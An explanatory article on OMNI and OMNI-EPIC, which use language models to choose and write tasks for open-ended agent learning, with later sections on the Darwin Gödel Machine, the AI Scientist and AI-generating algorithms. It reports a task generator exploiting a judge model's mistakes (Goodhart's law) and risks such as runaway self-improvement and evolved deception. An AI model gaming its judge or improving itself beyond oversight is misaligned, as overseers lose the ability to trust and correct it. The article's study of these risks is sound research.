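# OMNI and OMNI-EPIC: using foundation models to choose and write tasks for open-ended learning

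## What problem were OMNI and OMNI-EPIC built to solve?

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) chooses what an artificial agent should practise next by asking a large language model which tasks look interesting. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune described it in *OMNI* (2024), first released in June 2023. OMNI-EPIC (the second part stands for Environments Programmed in Code) also has the language model write each practice world as computer code. Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune described it in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Zhang and Clune are from the University of British Columbia, and Faldor and Cully are from Imperial College London.

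Engineers can train an agent to be very good at a specified task, such as Go or an Atari game. Once the agent has mastered it, more training on that task gains nothing, and a person has to think up the next one. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC were meant to keep finding new tasks automatically, without spending most of their effort on tasks that teach the agent nothing.

### Agents, tasks and curricula

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent is usually a neural network that controls a simulated body or a game character. A program scores the outcome of the agent's actions with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network to collect as much reward as possible. A task consists of an environment and a reward function that defines the goal, so two tasks can share an environment and differ only in what earns reward.

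Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, trained agents to reach a target in the video game Minecraft. In the easiest of five tasks, the target is in the same room as the agent. Harder tasks put lava or a wall in the way, and the hardest has four rooms with lava and walls between them in random order. Suppose the agent earns one point for reaching the target and nothing otherwise. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so in a single room it will sometimes reach the target and earn a point that training can build on. In the four-room task it will almost never reach the target, which leaves training with no rewards to build on. The results roughly fit this explanation. An agent trained only on the hardest task made no progress, and one trained on an even mix of the five progressed slowly. Training worked better with a curriculum, meaning an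 order of tasks in which the easier ones prepare the agent for the harder ones. The researchers set one by hand (200,000 steps on the easiest task, 600,000 on the hardest), and a program that chose the order did about as well.

Somebody still had to invent the five tasks.

### Open-endedness and POET

An open-ended algorithm is meant to keep producing new and interesting tasks or solutions without a fixed end point. The standard examples are natural evolution and human science and art. Evolution produced tall trees, then giraffes and caterpillars as different ways of eating their leaves, and it has continued for billions of years.

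The case for building such algorithms rests on the argument in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) that the path to an ambitious result often runs through intermediate achievements, called stepping stones, that look nothing like the result and that nobody can list beforehand. If that is right, no person can write the whole curriculum, and the algorithm has to discover it. But it can only discover tasks within its space of possible tasks, so that space needs to be very large. For example, endless practice at Go, even against an improving opponent, will not produce an agent that writes poetry.

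POET was an early attempt at the whole programme, and Lehman, Stanley and Clune all had a hand in it. It invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate walker for each course. It starts from flat ground and repeats three operations:

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering courses whose walkers already do well. It keeps a new course only if a walker's score there falls between 50 and 300, which rules out the hopeless and the trivial, and it gives priority to the courses least like those it has already made.
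2. It trains every walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and where a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The results supported the claim about stepping stones. Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly. Success required a score of 230, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they had learned to advance to the obstacle and stand still. A step-by-step curriculum leading directly to the target course also fell short on the harder courses. Without the exchange of walkers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class.

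POET's courses could vary in only a few ways. The researchers described each one by five quantities (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness) and set a maximum for each quantity. They acknowledged that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the five numbers with a small neural network that draws far more varied terrain, because innovation under the old scheme would run out. But the system could still only generate terrain, so its walker would never encounter a door or a ball, however long POET ran.

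### Uniform sampling and learning progress

The obvious remedy is to widen the space of tasks, in the extreme case to every task that words can describe. But many of those tasks are impossible, nonsensical, too hard or too easy, as Clune points out in the lecture slides *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. An agent that picks among them uniformly at random will waste nearly all its time.

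Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, calculate how much training effort uniform task sampling wastes. If N tasks form a chain in which mastering each one makes only the next learnable, the agent can learn only one new task at any moment, so only one attempt in N is useful. If the agent needs H attempts at that task in each training batch, the batch must contain N × H attempts, and probably more, since the failures add noise. With a hundred tasks, 99% of the effort goes to tasks the agent has already mastered or cannot yet do, and the useful share approaches zero as N grows.

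Their remedy was to sample tasks by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently. A task the agent always fails shows no change, and neither does one it always completes, so both drop out of the curriculum. What remains is the band of tasks on which the agent is currently improving. (The exact calculation, which OMNI takes over, belongs with OMNI's method.)

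Choosing tasks of middling difficulty, say those on which the agent succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, can fail because practice can't always change the success rate. In Minecraft, an agent can collect jungle planks only if the game starts it in a jungle. If that happens one time in five, even a perfect agent succeeds 20% of the time, and a rule based on difficulty would keep assigning the task forever, although the agent's learning progress on it is zero. Kanitscheider and colleagues also counted falls in the success rate as progress, so that a task the agent was forgetting came back into the curriculum. When they counted only rises, the agent repeatedly lost and relearned a large part of what it knew.

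In their experiment, a Minecraft agent had to obtain any of 107 items on command. It learned to get 17 of them more than 5% of the time with uniform sampling, and 82 with the best curriculum. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of learning progress, because the best version also gave the agent a bonus for obtaining items it could not yet reliably get, and that bonus improved results considerably even under uniform sampling. Adding learning progress to the bonus raised the count further. The researchers plotted only one run of each version because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs.

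The Minecraft researchers had chosen their 107 items by hand, so every one was a sensible thing to want. An unlimited space of tasks has no such filter. As Zhang and colleagues observe, it contains countless tasks that an agent can learn but that hold no interest, including minor variations of tasks it has already learned. For example, an agent could keep rearranging silverware, laying the fork to the left of the plate and then slightly further to the left. Each time it fails at a new arrangement, practises and then succeeds, its learning progress looks just like that of an agent learning to cook. If each of six pieces can lie in any of ten positions of its own, there are a million arrangements to learn. Clune's slides give the example of an agent that recites ever more digits of pi, and Faldor and colleagues describe one that kicks a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Learning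 progress measures whether the agent can learn a task now, not whether the task is worth learning, and in a large enough space the learnable but pointless tasks will far outnumber the rest.

### Why formulas for novelty go wrong

To fix this, researchers have tried many times to define a second score, for how new or interesting a task is. Zhang and colleagues call the failure to find one an Achilles heel of the field. They attribute it to Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A formula for novelty may agree well with human judgement on ordinary cases, but an algorithm that maximises the formula will search out the cases where the two disagree.

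Novelty search shows how this happens. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze, and instead of rewarding robots for ending near the exit they rewarded them for ending somewhere new. The novelty of a robot x was its average distance from the k most similar robots among its contemporaries and an archive of earlier ones:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

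where μᵢ is the i-th nearest of those robots and dist compares the places where two robots stopped. In a maze full of dead ends that lead towards the exit and then stop, the formula did remarkably well. It produced a robot that solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, against 3 of 40 when the reward was closeness to the exit.

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now leave the maze and wander across the empty plain in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, and the formula rewarded that as much as getting past a difficult corner. (Rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better, with 2 successes in 100 runs, so the result doesn't support going back to fixed objectives.) The walls of the closed maze had helped novelty search by leaving few ways to be new that did not involve learning to navigate.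 Open-ended learning needs a space with few such constraints, and the formula did worst in that kind of space.

Rewards for curiosity have a similar history. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 1991, proposing to reward an agent for its own prediction errors so that it seeks out what it does not yet understand. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and found that many learned to play well without ever receiving the game's score. They suspected this was partly because designers lay out games so that seeing new things and making progress go together. To test how curiosity handles randomness, they returned to a nine-room maze in which it had helped an agent find a distant goal, and added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel whenever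 it chose. The agent could not predict the next picture, so the television was an endless source of reward. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested a later curiosity method that was reputed to resist the noisy-television problem, and found that it still gave its highest rewards at the noisy screen. The study's own modification reduced the effect but didn't remove it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber's early answer was to reward only errors that shrink over time. Random noise never becomes more predictable, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. This is the same idea as learning progress, and it deals with the television problem but not the silverware problem.

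*Enhanced POET* made perhaps the most careful attempt. It judged a new course by how it ranks the existing walkers, without describing the terrain. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. A course that changes the ranking in this way probably poses a new kind of challenge. This measure was a real advance because it does not depend on the domain, but it can't distinguish a pointless new challenge from a worthwhile one.

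### Asking a model instead

Lehman, Stanley and Clune had spent more than a decade on methods of this kind, so OMNI is partly a critique of their own earlier work. It proposes replacing the formulas with a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad and mostly human-made data. People cannot define what makes a task interesting, but they can recognise it and have written about it at great length. Foundation models have absorbed those judgements from their training text. As Clune puts it, "We can just ask them!" If the model is told that the agent can already lay a table, it should reject moving a fork one centimetre to the left and choose something like boiling an egg.

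The idea caught on quickly. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that the field's main historical challenge has been to produce things that are both novel and interesting to humans, and that foundation models capture what humans find interesting. But it cites OMNI for this, so it isn't independent support. Goodhart's law can still apply, because a model's judgement is also a measure, and an algorithm that selects tasks by it makes it a target. The bet is that trivial variations are far less likely to satisfy a judgement that draws on so much human writing and considers what the agent has already learned than to satisfy a measure of distance between two points. OMNI therefore still uses learning progress to estimate which tasks the agent can learn, and uses the foundation model to judge which of those are worth learning.

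## How does OMNI choose the next task, and did it help?

OMNI trains one agent on a long list of tasks, each with a weight that sets how often the agent practises it. At regular intervals, the program tests the agent on every task and recalculates the weights. It first raises the weights of tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. A language model then labels each task as interesting or boring, and the program cuts the weights of the boring ones almost to zero.

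### Calculating learning progress

The learning-progress calculation in *OMNI* comes, with one addition, from the Minecraft study by Kanitscheider and colleagues. Success rates are noisy, because each test contains a limited number of attempts. The difference between two tests close together is therefore mostly chance, while a comparison of two distant tests misses recent changes. The remedy is to compare two running averages. If s is the latest success rate on a task, the program updates a fast average r and then a slow average g:

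r ← 0.1 × s + 0.9 × r

g ← 0.1 × r + 0.9 × g

When the agent starts to improve, r rises first and g follows. Once the success rate settles, g catches up and the gap closes.

Before subtracting one average from the other, the program passes both through a function that magnifies differences between low success rates:

f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)), with θ = 0.1

learning progress = |f(r) − f(g)|

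With this function, a rise in success rate from 0% to 5% counts as 0.32 and a rise from 95% to 100% as 0.006. Kanitscheider and colleagues favored low success rates because they wanted an agent that learns many tasks rather than perfecting a few, and a task with a low success rate is more likely to be new. Such a task also needs more practice, because the agent rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. The function uses the absolute value of the change, so a task that the agent is forgetting also scores.

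Suppose an agent that has always failed at a task suddenly starts completing it half the time. After one test, r is 5%, g is 0.5%, and learning progress is 0.28. After fifty tests, r is 49.7%, g is 48.5%, and learning progress has fallen to 0.005. The agent still fails half the time, but it has stopped improving, so the task loses its priority.

OMNI's addition deals with luck. Random actions complete some easy tasks quite often, and because the function shrinks changes at high success rates, those tasks would get little practice before the agent had learned them. OMNI therefore measures success relative to a policy that acts at random:

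s = (e − c) / (1 − c),

where e is the agent's measured success rate and c is the random policy's. If random actions succeed 40% of the time, an agent that also succeeds 40% of the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.5. In a shorter experiment, agents trained with this correction learned more tasks than agents trained without it.

Finally, the program standardises the learning-progress scores across tasks, passes them through an S-shaped curve and scales the results so they add up to 1. The tasks with the most progress get the largest weights.

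### Asking which tasks are interesting

The model of interestingness was GPT-3 in the first experiments and GPT-4 in the later ones. The GPT-3 prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and lists the tasks the player can do well. GPT-3 then answers True or False for each of the other tasks. The GPT-4 prompt also describes interesting tasks as novel, diverse, worth learning and sufficiently different from those the agent can already do, and it instructs GPT-4 to give its reasoning before answering.

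The program builds the list of interesting tasks one at a time:

1. It takes the task with the highest success rate that has no label yet and marks it as interesting.
2. It prompts the model to say which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can do the tasks marked so far.
3. It sets the boring ones aside and returns to the first step, until every task has a label.

If the agent is best at collecting wood, for example, "collect wood" goes on the list and the model should reject "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood". The next task might be placing a table. A task the agent has mastered can stay on the list, but its learning progress is close to zero, so the agent seldom practises it.

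The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If three tasks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model labels the last two boring, their weights fall to 0.0003 and 0.0002. After rescaling, the first task gets 0.5 / 0.5005, or about 99.9%, of the practice.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools, and must make simpler tools before better ones. Zhang and colleagues removed the enemies and the need for food, and treated the 15 remaining tasks as the interesting ones. They added 90 boring tasks, all repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed by definition, to represent everything far too hard for the agent at present.

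BabyAI is a grid of four small rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks are chains of one to five instructions, such as "go to a ball, then open a door". In both settings the researchers trained ten agents with each method for 100 million steps, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians.

| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
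|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: tasks learned (of 105 possible) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: average success on the 105 | 3% | 42% | 56% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI: average success | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.75% |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 against 46, although they hardly practised them directly. This is probably because advanced tools use up a lot of material, so an agent learning to make an iron pickaxe gets plenty of practice at collecting wood. OMNI's lead therefore doesn't depend on scoring only the tasks its authors preferred. In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but more than 99% remained unlearned.

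The researchers also replaced the language model with an oracle, a list of interesting tasks they wrote by hand. The list contained the 15 original tasks in Crafter and the single-instruction tasks in BabyAI. OMNI did about as well as the oracle in both, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant.

### Letting GPT-4 propose the tasks

Because a program cannot test an agent on every task in an infinite list, Zhang and colleagues built a second version of OMNI and ran it in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D simulation of a kitchen. GPT-4 receives a list of tasks the agent does well and tasks it has tried but cannot yet do, and proposes three more that should be learnable and interesting. In one example, an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick anything up. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee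 machine. OMNI adds the new tasks to a growing list and uses learning progress to set how often the agent practises each one.

GPT-4 also writes the test of success as a sequence of states that the kitchen must pass through. For the potato task, the potato must be visible, then the knife must be visible, and then the potato must be sliced. The simulator can check this automatically, so nobody has to write a reward for each task. But the check can be looser than the task description, as it is here, where the agent doesn't have to use the knife to pass.

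After a million training steps, agents trained with OMNI had learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone and none when they were sampled uniformly. A task counted as learned if the success rate was above 60%.

### How much of this is due to the model's judgement?

Comparing OMNI with uniform sampling is a weak test, because 91% of the tasks in the Crafter list always fail and uniform sampling wastes most of its attempts on them. The comparison with learning progress alone is more informative, and OMNI's advantage there depends on the language model picking out the boring tasks.

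In Crafter, the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and their prompt largely revealed how to identify them. Its three worked examples all mark repeats of a mastered task as boring. If the player can collect wood, "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" are labelled False. All 90 boring tasks follow this pattern, so GPT-3 only had to continue it. The examples in the BabyAI prompt also describe recombinations of mastered instructions as not interesting. The near-tie with the oracle shows that the models applied such rules reliably, but it is much weaker evidence that they had learned a general human sense of what is interesting.

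A control experiment in *OMNI* supports this reading. The researchers replaced the language model with a simpler judge, which turned each task description into a list of numbers (a sentence embedding) and treated descriptions with similar numbers as repeats. This judge did as well as OMNI in the main Crafter setting. OMNI beat it only after the researchers added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", so that result is the better evidence for using a language model. The simpler judge tended to overrate compound tasks because their descriptions looked new, whereas a language model can take into account that the agent already knows both parts. With compound tasks included, OMNI's agents learned 96 tasks, against 67 with learning progress alone and 101 with the oracle.

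OMNI did worse when the tasks included synonyms. The researchers added tasks such as "gather wood", which has the same goal as "collect wood", and GPT-3 rejected them as boring. But the agent knew no English and received each word as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn what "gather" meant from scratch. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 using the oracle. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the agent did not know the words, OMNI's total rose to 393.

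*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects that what helps a person learn may not help an artificial learner, and the synonym result is a small example of this. A better prompt solved the problem here because the researchers knew what the model had got wrong. In a larger space of tasks, they may not notice such errors.

The kitchen experiment avoids the problem of worked examples, since its prompt has none, but its baselines were poor. They used random sequences of up to ten kitchen states, and the researchers removed only the physically impossible ones, such as picking up the fridge. One remaining task combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing a loaf. Most were too difficult for a beginner. The researchers told GPT-4 to propose tasks at the agent's level, so OMNI may have won because its tasks were easier, not because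 they were more interesting. A fairer baseline would have used short random tasks. The totals of 13 and 2 also may not come from comparable lists, because the researchers tested each method only on tasks that had already come up in sampling, and proposing easier tasks would raise a method's total.

### Do models and people find the same things interesting?

In the OMNI experiments, the researchers did not ask anyone else what they found interesting. GPT-3 and the original GPT-4 are also long out of date, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. Since 2025, several groups have directly compared newer models' judgments with people's, with mixed results.

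Language models' average ratings of interest often agree with people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people and 12 language models rate how interesting competition mathematics problems were. A model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. One half of the people's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. However, there were only 18 problems, and most models did not reproduce the spread of people's ratings. The reasoning models also ranked the problems nearly the same way for interest as for difficulty, which people did not, so using such a model to judge interest would push an agent towards hard tasks.

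Models agreed with people much less on problems that language models had written, which are more relevant to a system that invents its own tasks. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, too low to rule out chance in a sample of that size. Models that agreed well with people on human-written problems did not reliably do so on these.

OMNI is meant to reject close variants of existing tasks, and these are the hardest test of a model's judgement of what is interesting. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared a language model's ratings with the theorems that mathematicians single out in a large library of computer-checked proofs. When the model saw one theorem that contributors had listed as a main result and one that they had not, it rated the listed one higher 76% of the time. Gangloff then had a language model write dull variants of well-regarded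 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, which are comparable to a task that only moves the fork one centimetre to the left. The rating model ranked the real theorem above its variants in 45% of the groups, where random choice would give 26%. It was an open model from 2024, and a current one might do considerably better.

The form of the question also matters. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and GPT-4o gave mostly the same yes-or-no answers about whether images were interesting, but largely because both said yes to almost all of them. OMNI also asks for yes-or-no answers. It gives the model a list of mastered tasks to compare each candidate with, which should help, and ranking the candidates against one another might help more.

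More capable models do not always judge games more as people do. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, collected judgements from more than 450 people on 121 board games, most of them newly invented. Models that reasoned before answering predicted people's ratings of fun better than models that did not, but more advanced reasoning models were not consistently better than less advanced ones. Fairness can be calculated for many of the games, and GPT-5's estimates were closer to the correct values than those of its predecessor, o3, but further from people's estimates.

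Choosing goals over time is different from rating them once. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game with six potions, each with a hidden recipe. On every turn the player picks a potion and tries to brew it. The 175 people tended to work through the potions and learn several recipes, though individuals varied widely. GPT-5 tended to find an easy recipe and repeat it, so it scored well during the game but badly on a surprise test of all the potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes, but its runs were far more alike than people's. Instructing two of the models to act like the human participants changed little.

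Molinaro and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested the assumption behind OMNI, that models have absorbed human notions of what is interesting. Their experiment doesn't quite test it either, because their models chose goals for themselves, while OMNI uses a model to help choose tasks for another learner. OMNI would correct GPT-5's main fault, since learning progress drops to zero on a recipe that the agent has mastered, but it would not correct a model's preference for certain kinds of task. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked people and GPT-4o to invent ways of passing the time with the objects in a room. When GPT-4o was given a participant's personality profile, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic, and few were the household activities that made up 32% of people's tasks. Human raters nevertheless found GPT-4o's tasks more fun and more novel. A robot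 trained on such tasks might not learn many everyday physical activities, and rating the tasks for fun and novelty would not reveal the gap.

These studies support using a language model as a rough filter, but they give much less reason to trust it with close variants or with tasks another model has written. None of them covers the models of late 2026.

### When the judge becomes the target

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to any model of interestingness, including their own, once an algorithm optimises against it. For example, a task generator trained to produce tasks the model rates highly could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, even if the model usually agrees with people.

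The OMNI experiments hardly tested this danger. In Crafter and BabyAI the list of tasks was fixed, so nothing was searching for tasks that would fool the judge. In the kitchen GPT-4 proposed new tasks, but nobody trained it to win approval. The danger is greater in OMNI-EPIC, where one model writes each new task and another checks it, discarding the uninteresting ones.

The OMNI paper proposes correcting the judge's errors through open-endedness with human feedback. This follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their preferences, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. That method can teach a simulated body to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. In OMNI, people would rate the judge's verdicts on tasks, and developers would retrain the judge on those ratings as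 often as necessary to correct errors as the task generator exposes them.

*OMNI* describes this remedy but does not test it. Asking people for ratings repeatedly would bring back some of the labour the method was meant to save. Developers would also have to decide whose ratings to use, because people differ. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people who valued openness to change invented tasks that others rated as more novel and more fun. The mathematics ratings collected by Mishra and colleagues also varied widely from person to person.

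## How do they fit Clune's plan for AI that produces AI, and what are the risks?

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC are part of a plan that Clune set out in *AI-GAs* (2019), four years before OMNI. The goal is general AI, which roughly means AI at least as smart as a person. Clune proposes that researchers write an algorithm that produces such an AI, which he calls an AI-generating algorithm, instead of designing the AI themselves.

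### The three pillars

Clune argues that most of the field follows a "manual path" in two phases. First, researchers invent and refine components of intelligence, such as a kind of memory or a way of exploring, one at a time. Then someone must combine the right versions of dozens or hundreds of these components into one machine. Researchers rarely mention this second phase, which Clune calls Herculean. A component that works well with some others can fail with the rest, and the most ambitious combinations he cited had about six to thirteen components. Combining them all might take an effort like the Apollo programme, but the profession rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

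An AI-generating algorithm would learn the components instead. Clune divides the work into three pillars:

1. **Learned architectures.** A search program designs the layout of the neural network.
2. **Learned learning algorithms.** A slow outer process trains a network to be a good learner, so that it picks up each new task quickly.
3. **Generated environments.** A program creates the worlds and tasks in which the agent learns, and puts them in a useful order.

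Clune gives two main reasons to expect his plan to work. The first is that learned systems have overtaken hand-designed ones before. For decades people wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. The second is that evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind, so the approach has succeeded at least once. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and neither argument shows that the approach is feasible with the computing power and time we have. Clune thought his plan was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but with "high uncertainty".

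The two paths have since become less distinct. OMNI relies on foundation models, which people designed. Clune had expected hybrids of the two and suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet.

### Darwin Completeness and the third pillar

Both systems belong to the third pillar, which Clune considered the least studied and probably the hardest. In 2019 it had two large gaps.

The first was the range of environments. Clune called a way of describing environments Darwin Complete if it can produce any possible learning environment. POET, which generated obstacle courses, fell far short. His own candidate was a neural network that generates training data for another network. In an early test, the second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from this data than from real examples, although the generated images were unrecognisable to people. Clune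 warned that such generators might be too expressive to search, and suggested confining them to a physics simulator.

OMNI-EPIC replaces the generating network with a language model that writes Python. Since Python can express any computation, Faldor and colleagues argue that the method could in principle create any environment a computer can simulate. Their experiments used a single simulator, so Python is Darwin Complete but the system they ran is not.

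The second gap was how to reward the generator, and Clune admitted that he had no answer. Rewarding intelligence directly would fail, just as selecting bacteria by IQ would fail because they would all score the same. His best suggestion was to favour environments that agents trained in earlier environments learn faster than untrained agents do, provided there is still something to learn. He also asked how to keep the environments relevant to people. OMNI's answer to both questions is its model of interestingness.

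Neither system attempts the other two pillars. OMNI-EPIC trains its agents with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that people designed.

### Two objections

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that searching a Darwin Complete space may be intractable. FunSearch, which uses a language model to evolve programs, gives a sense of scale. It took about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*).

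The reply is that the foundation model filters out uninteresting tasks, which narrows the search to a small and promising part of the space. OMNI's results in Crafter suggest this, but only for a fixed list of tasks. Nobody has measured how much computation the filter saves in an unlimited space. The filter also doesn't reduce the computation needed for the tasks it accepts, and OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each one.

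The other objection is that a judge trained on human text may keep the search close to what people already know. This matters because Clune criticised the manual path partly for being limited by human imagination. People can also be slow to recognise a good idea. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that for many years AI researchers could not tell how much potential deep neural networks had.

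Faldor and colleagues expect OMNI-EPIC's archive, a growing store of the tasks its agents have learned or failed, to carry the search further. They compare the process to science, in which a researcher reads earlier work, has an idea, checks it against the literature and publishes it for others to build on. Many small steps, each interesting in light of the last, could lead a long way from the start. They have not shown that this happens, and there is a reason to doubt it. If the judge wrongly rejects a valuable but unfamiliar task, OMNI-EPIC discards it and no later task can build on it.

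### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune's group has since applied similar methods to AI systems themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own program. (Jenny Zhang also led the work on OMNI.) The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new system tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats three steps:

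1. It picks an agent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new version on coding problems. It adds the version to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

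The language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work, stays the same. Only the surrounding program changes, for example by gaining better editing tools or a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% in the original program and 59.5% in the improved one. The agents improved less when the researchers removed the archive or had the original agent make all the edits. The starting agent was deliberately basic, so some of the gain came from adding tools that human engineers already used. One run took about two weeks.

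The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. They also set strict time limits and restricted network access. Agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded each change for people to review.

Like OMNI-EPIC, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of stepping stones, but it lacks OMNI's central mechanism, since no model judges whether a new agent is interesting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention such a filter only as future work, along with generating new tasks as the agent improves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that agents in systems such as OMNI-EPIC do not modify the process that improves them. A later system, Hyperagents, makes even the procedure for modifying agents editable.

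### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist comes closer to reusing OMNI's method. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* with Clune as a senior author. The system proposes ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. In one version, a language model adds ideas to a growing archive and scores each for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches the scientific literature and discards ideas too similar to existing work. OMNI-EPIC proposes and checks tasks in much the same way. The *Nature* paper cites OMNI-EPIC but credits the idea archive to open-ended algorithms in general.

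The researchers picked out the system's most promising outputs by hand at each stage and submitted three papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' consent. One received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers would have met the standard of the main conference. These results reflect the models of 2025, and the researchers found that newer models produced better papers.

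In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune looks beyond a single automated author and hopes for communities of AI scientists that endlessly build on one another's discoveries.

### Recursive

Clune has been a co-founder of Recursive, also called Recursive Superintelligence, since January 2026, according to his CV. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to start with AI that improves AI and then move into other sciences. In an announcement with Amazon, it says its AI proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next experiment. Four of its employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine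 paper with Clune, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the company's investors.

All this is close to OMNI in outlook. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, published in *Der Spiegel*, that Recursive's founders have been guarded about their methods, so it is unknown whether Recursive uses a model of interestingness. Clune told the magazine in July 2026 that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

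### What could go wrong

Clune wrote in 2019 that AI-generating algorithms are more dangerous than the manual path to AI. They are meant to start a runaway process, and it might start without warning. The same amount of computation could achieve little for years and then a great deal once somebody adds the last ingredient, and the researcher might find out only afterwards.

The resulting AI might also have bad values. An algorithm that imitates competition in nature could favour deception and violence because they help agents survive, and some people might use it anyway if they thought it was faster. People would probably understand the resulting AI less well than a machine they had built piece by piece. Clune also raised the possibility that artificial agents could suffer, if they can feel. Evolution caused enormous suffering on the way to human intelligence, and a simulated version might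 do the same.

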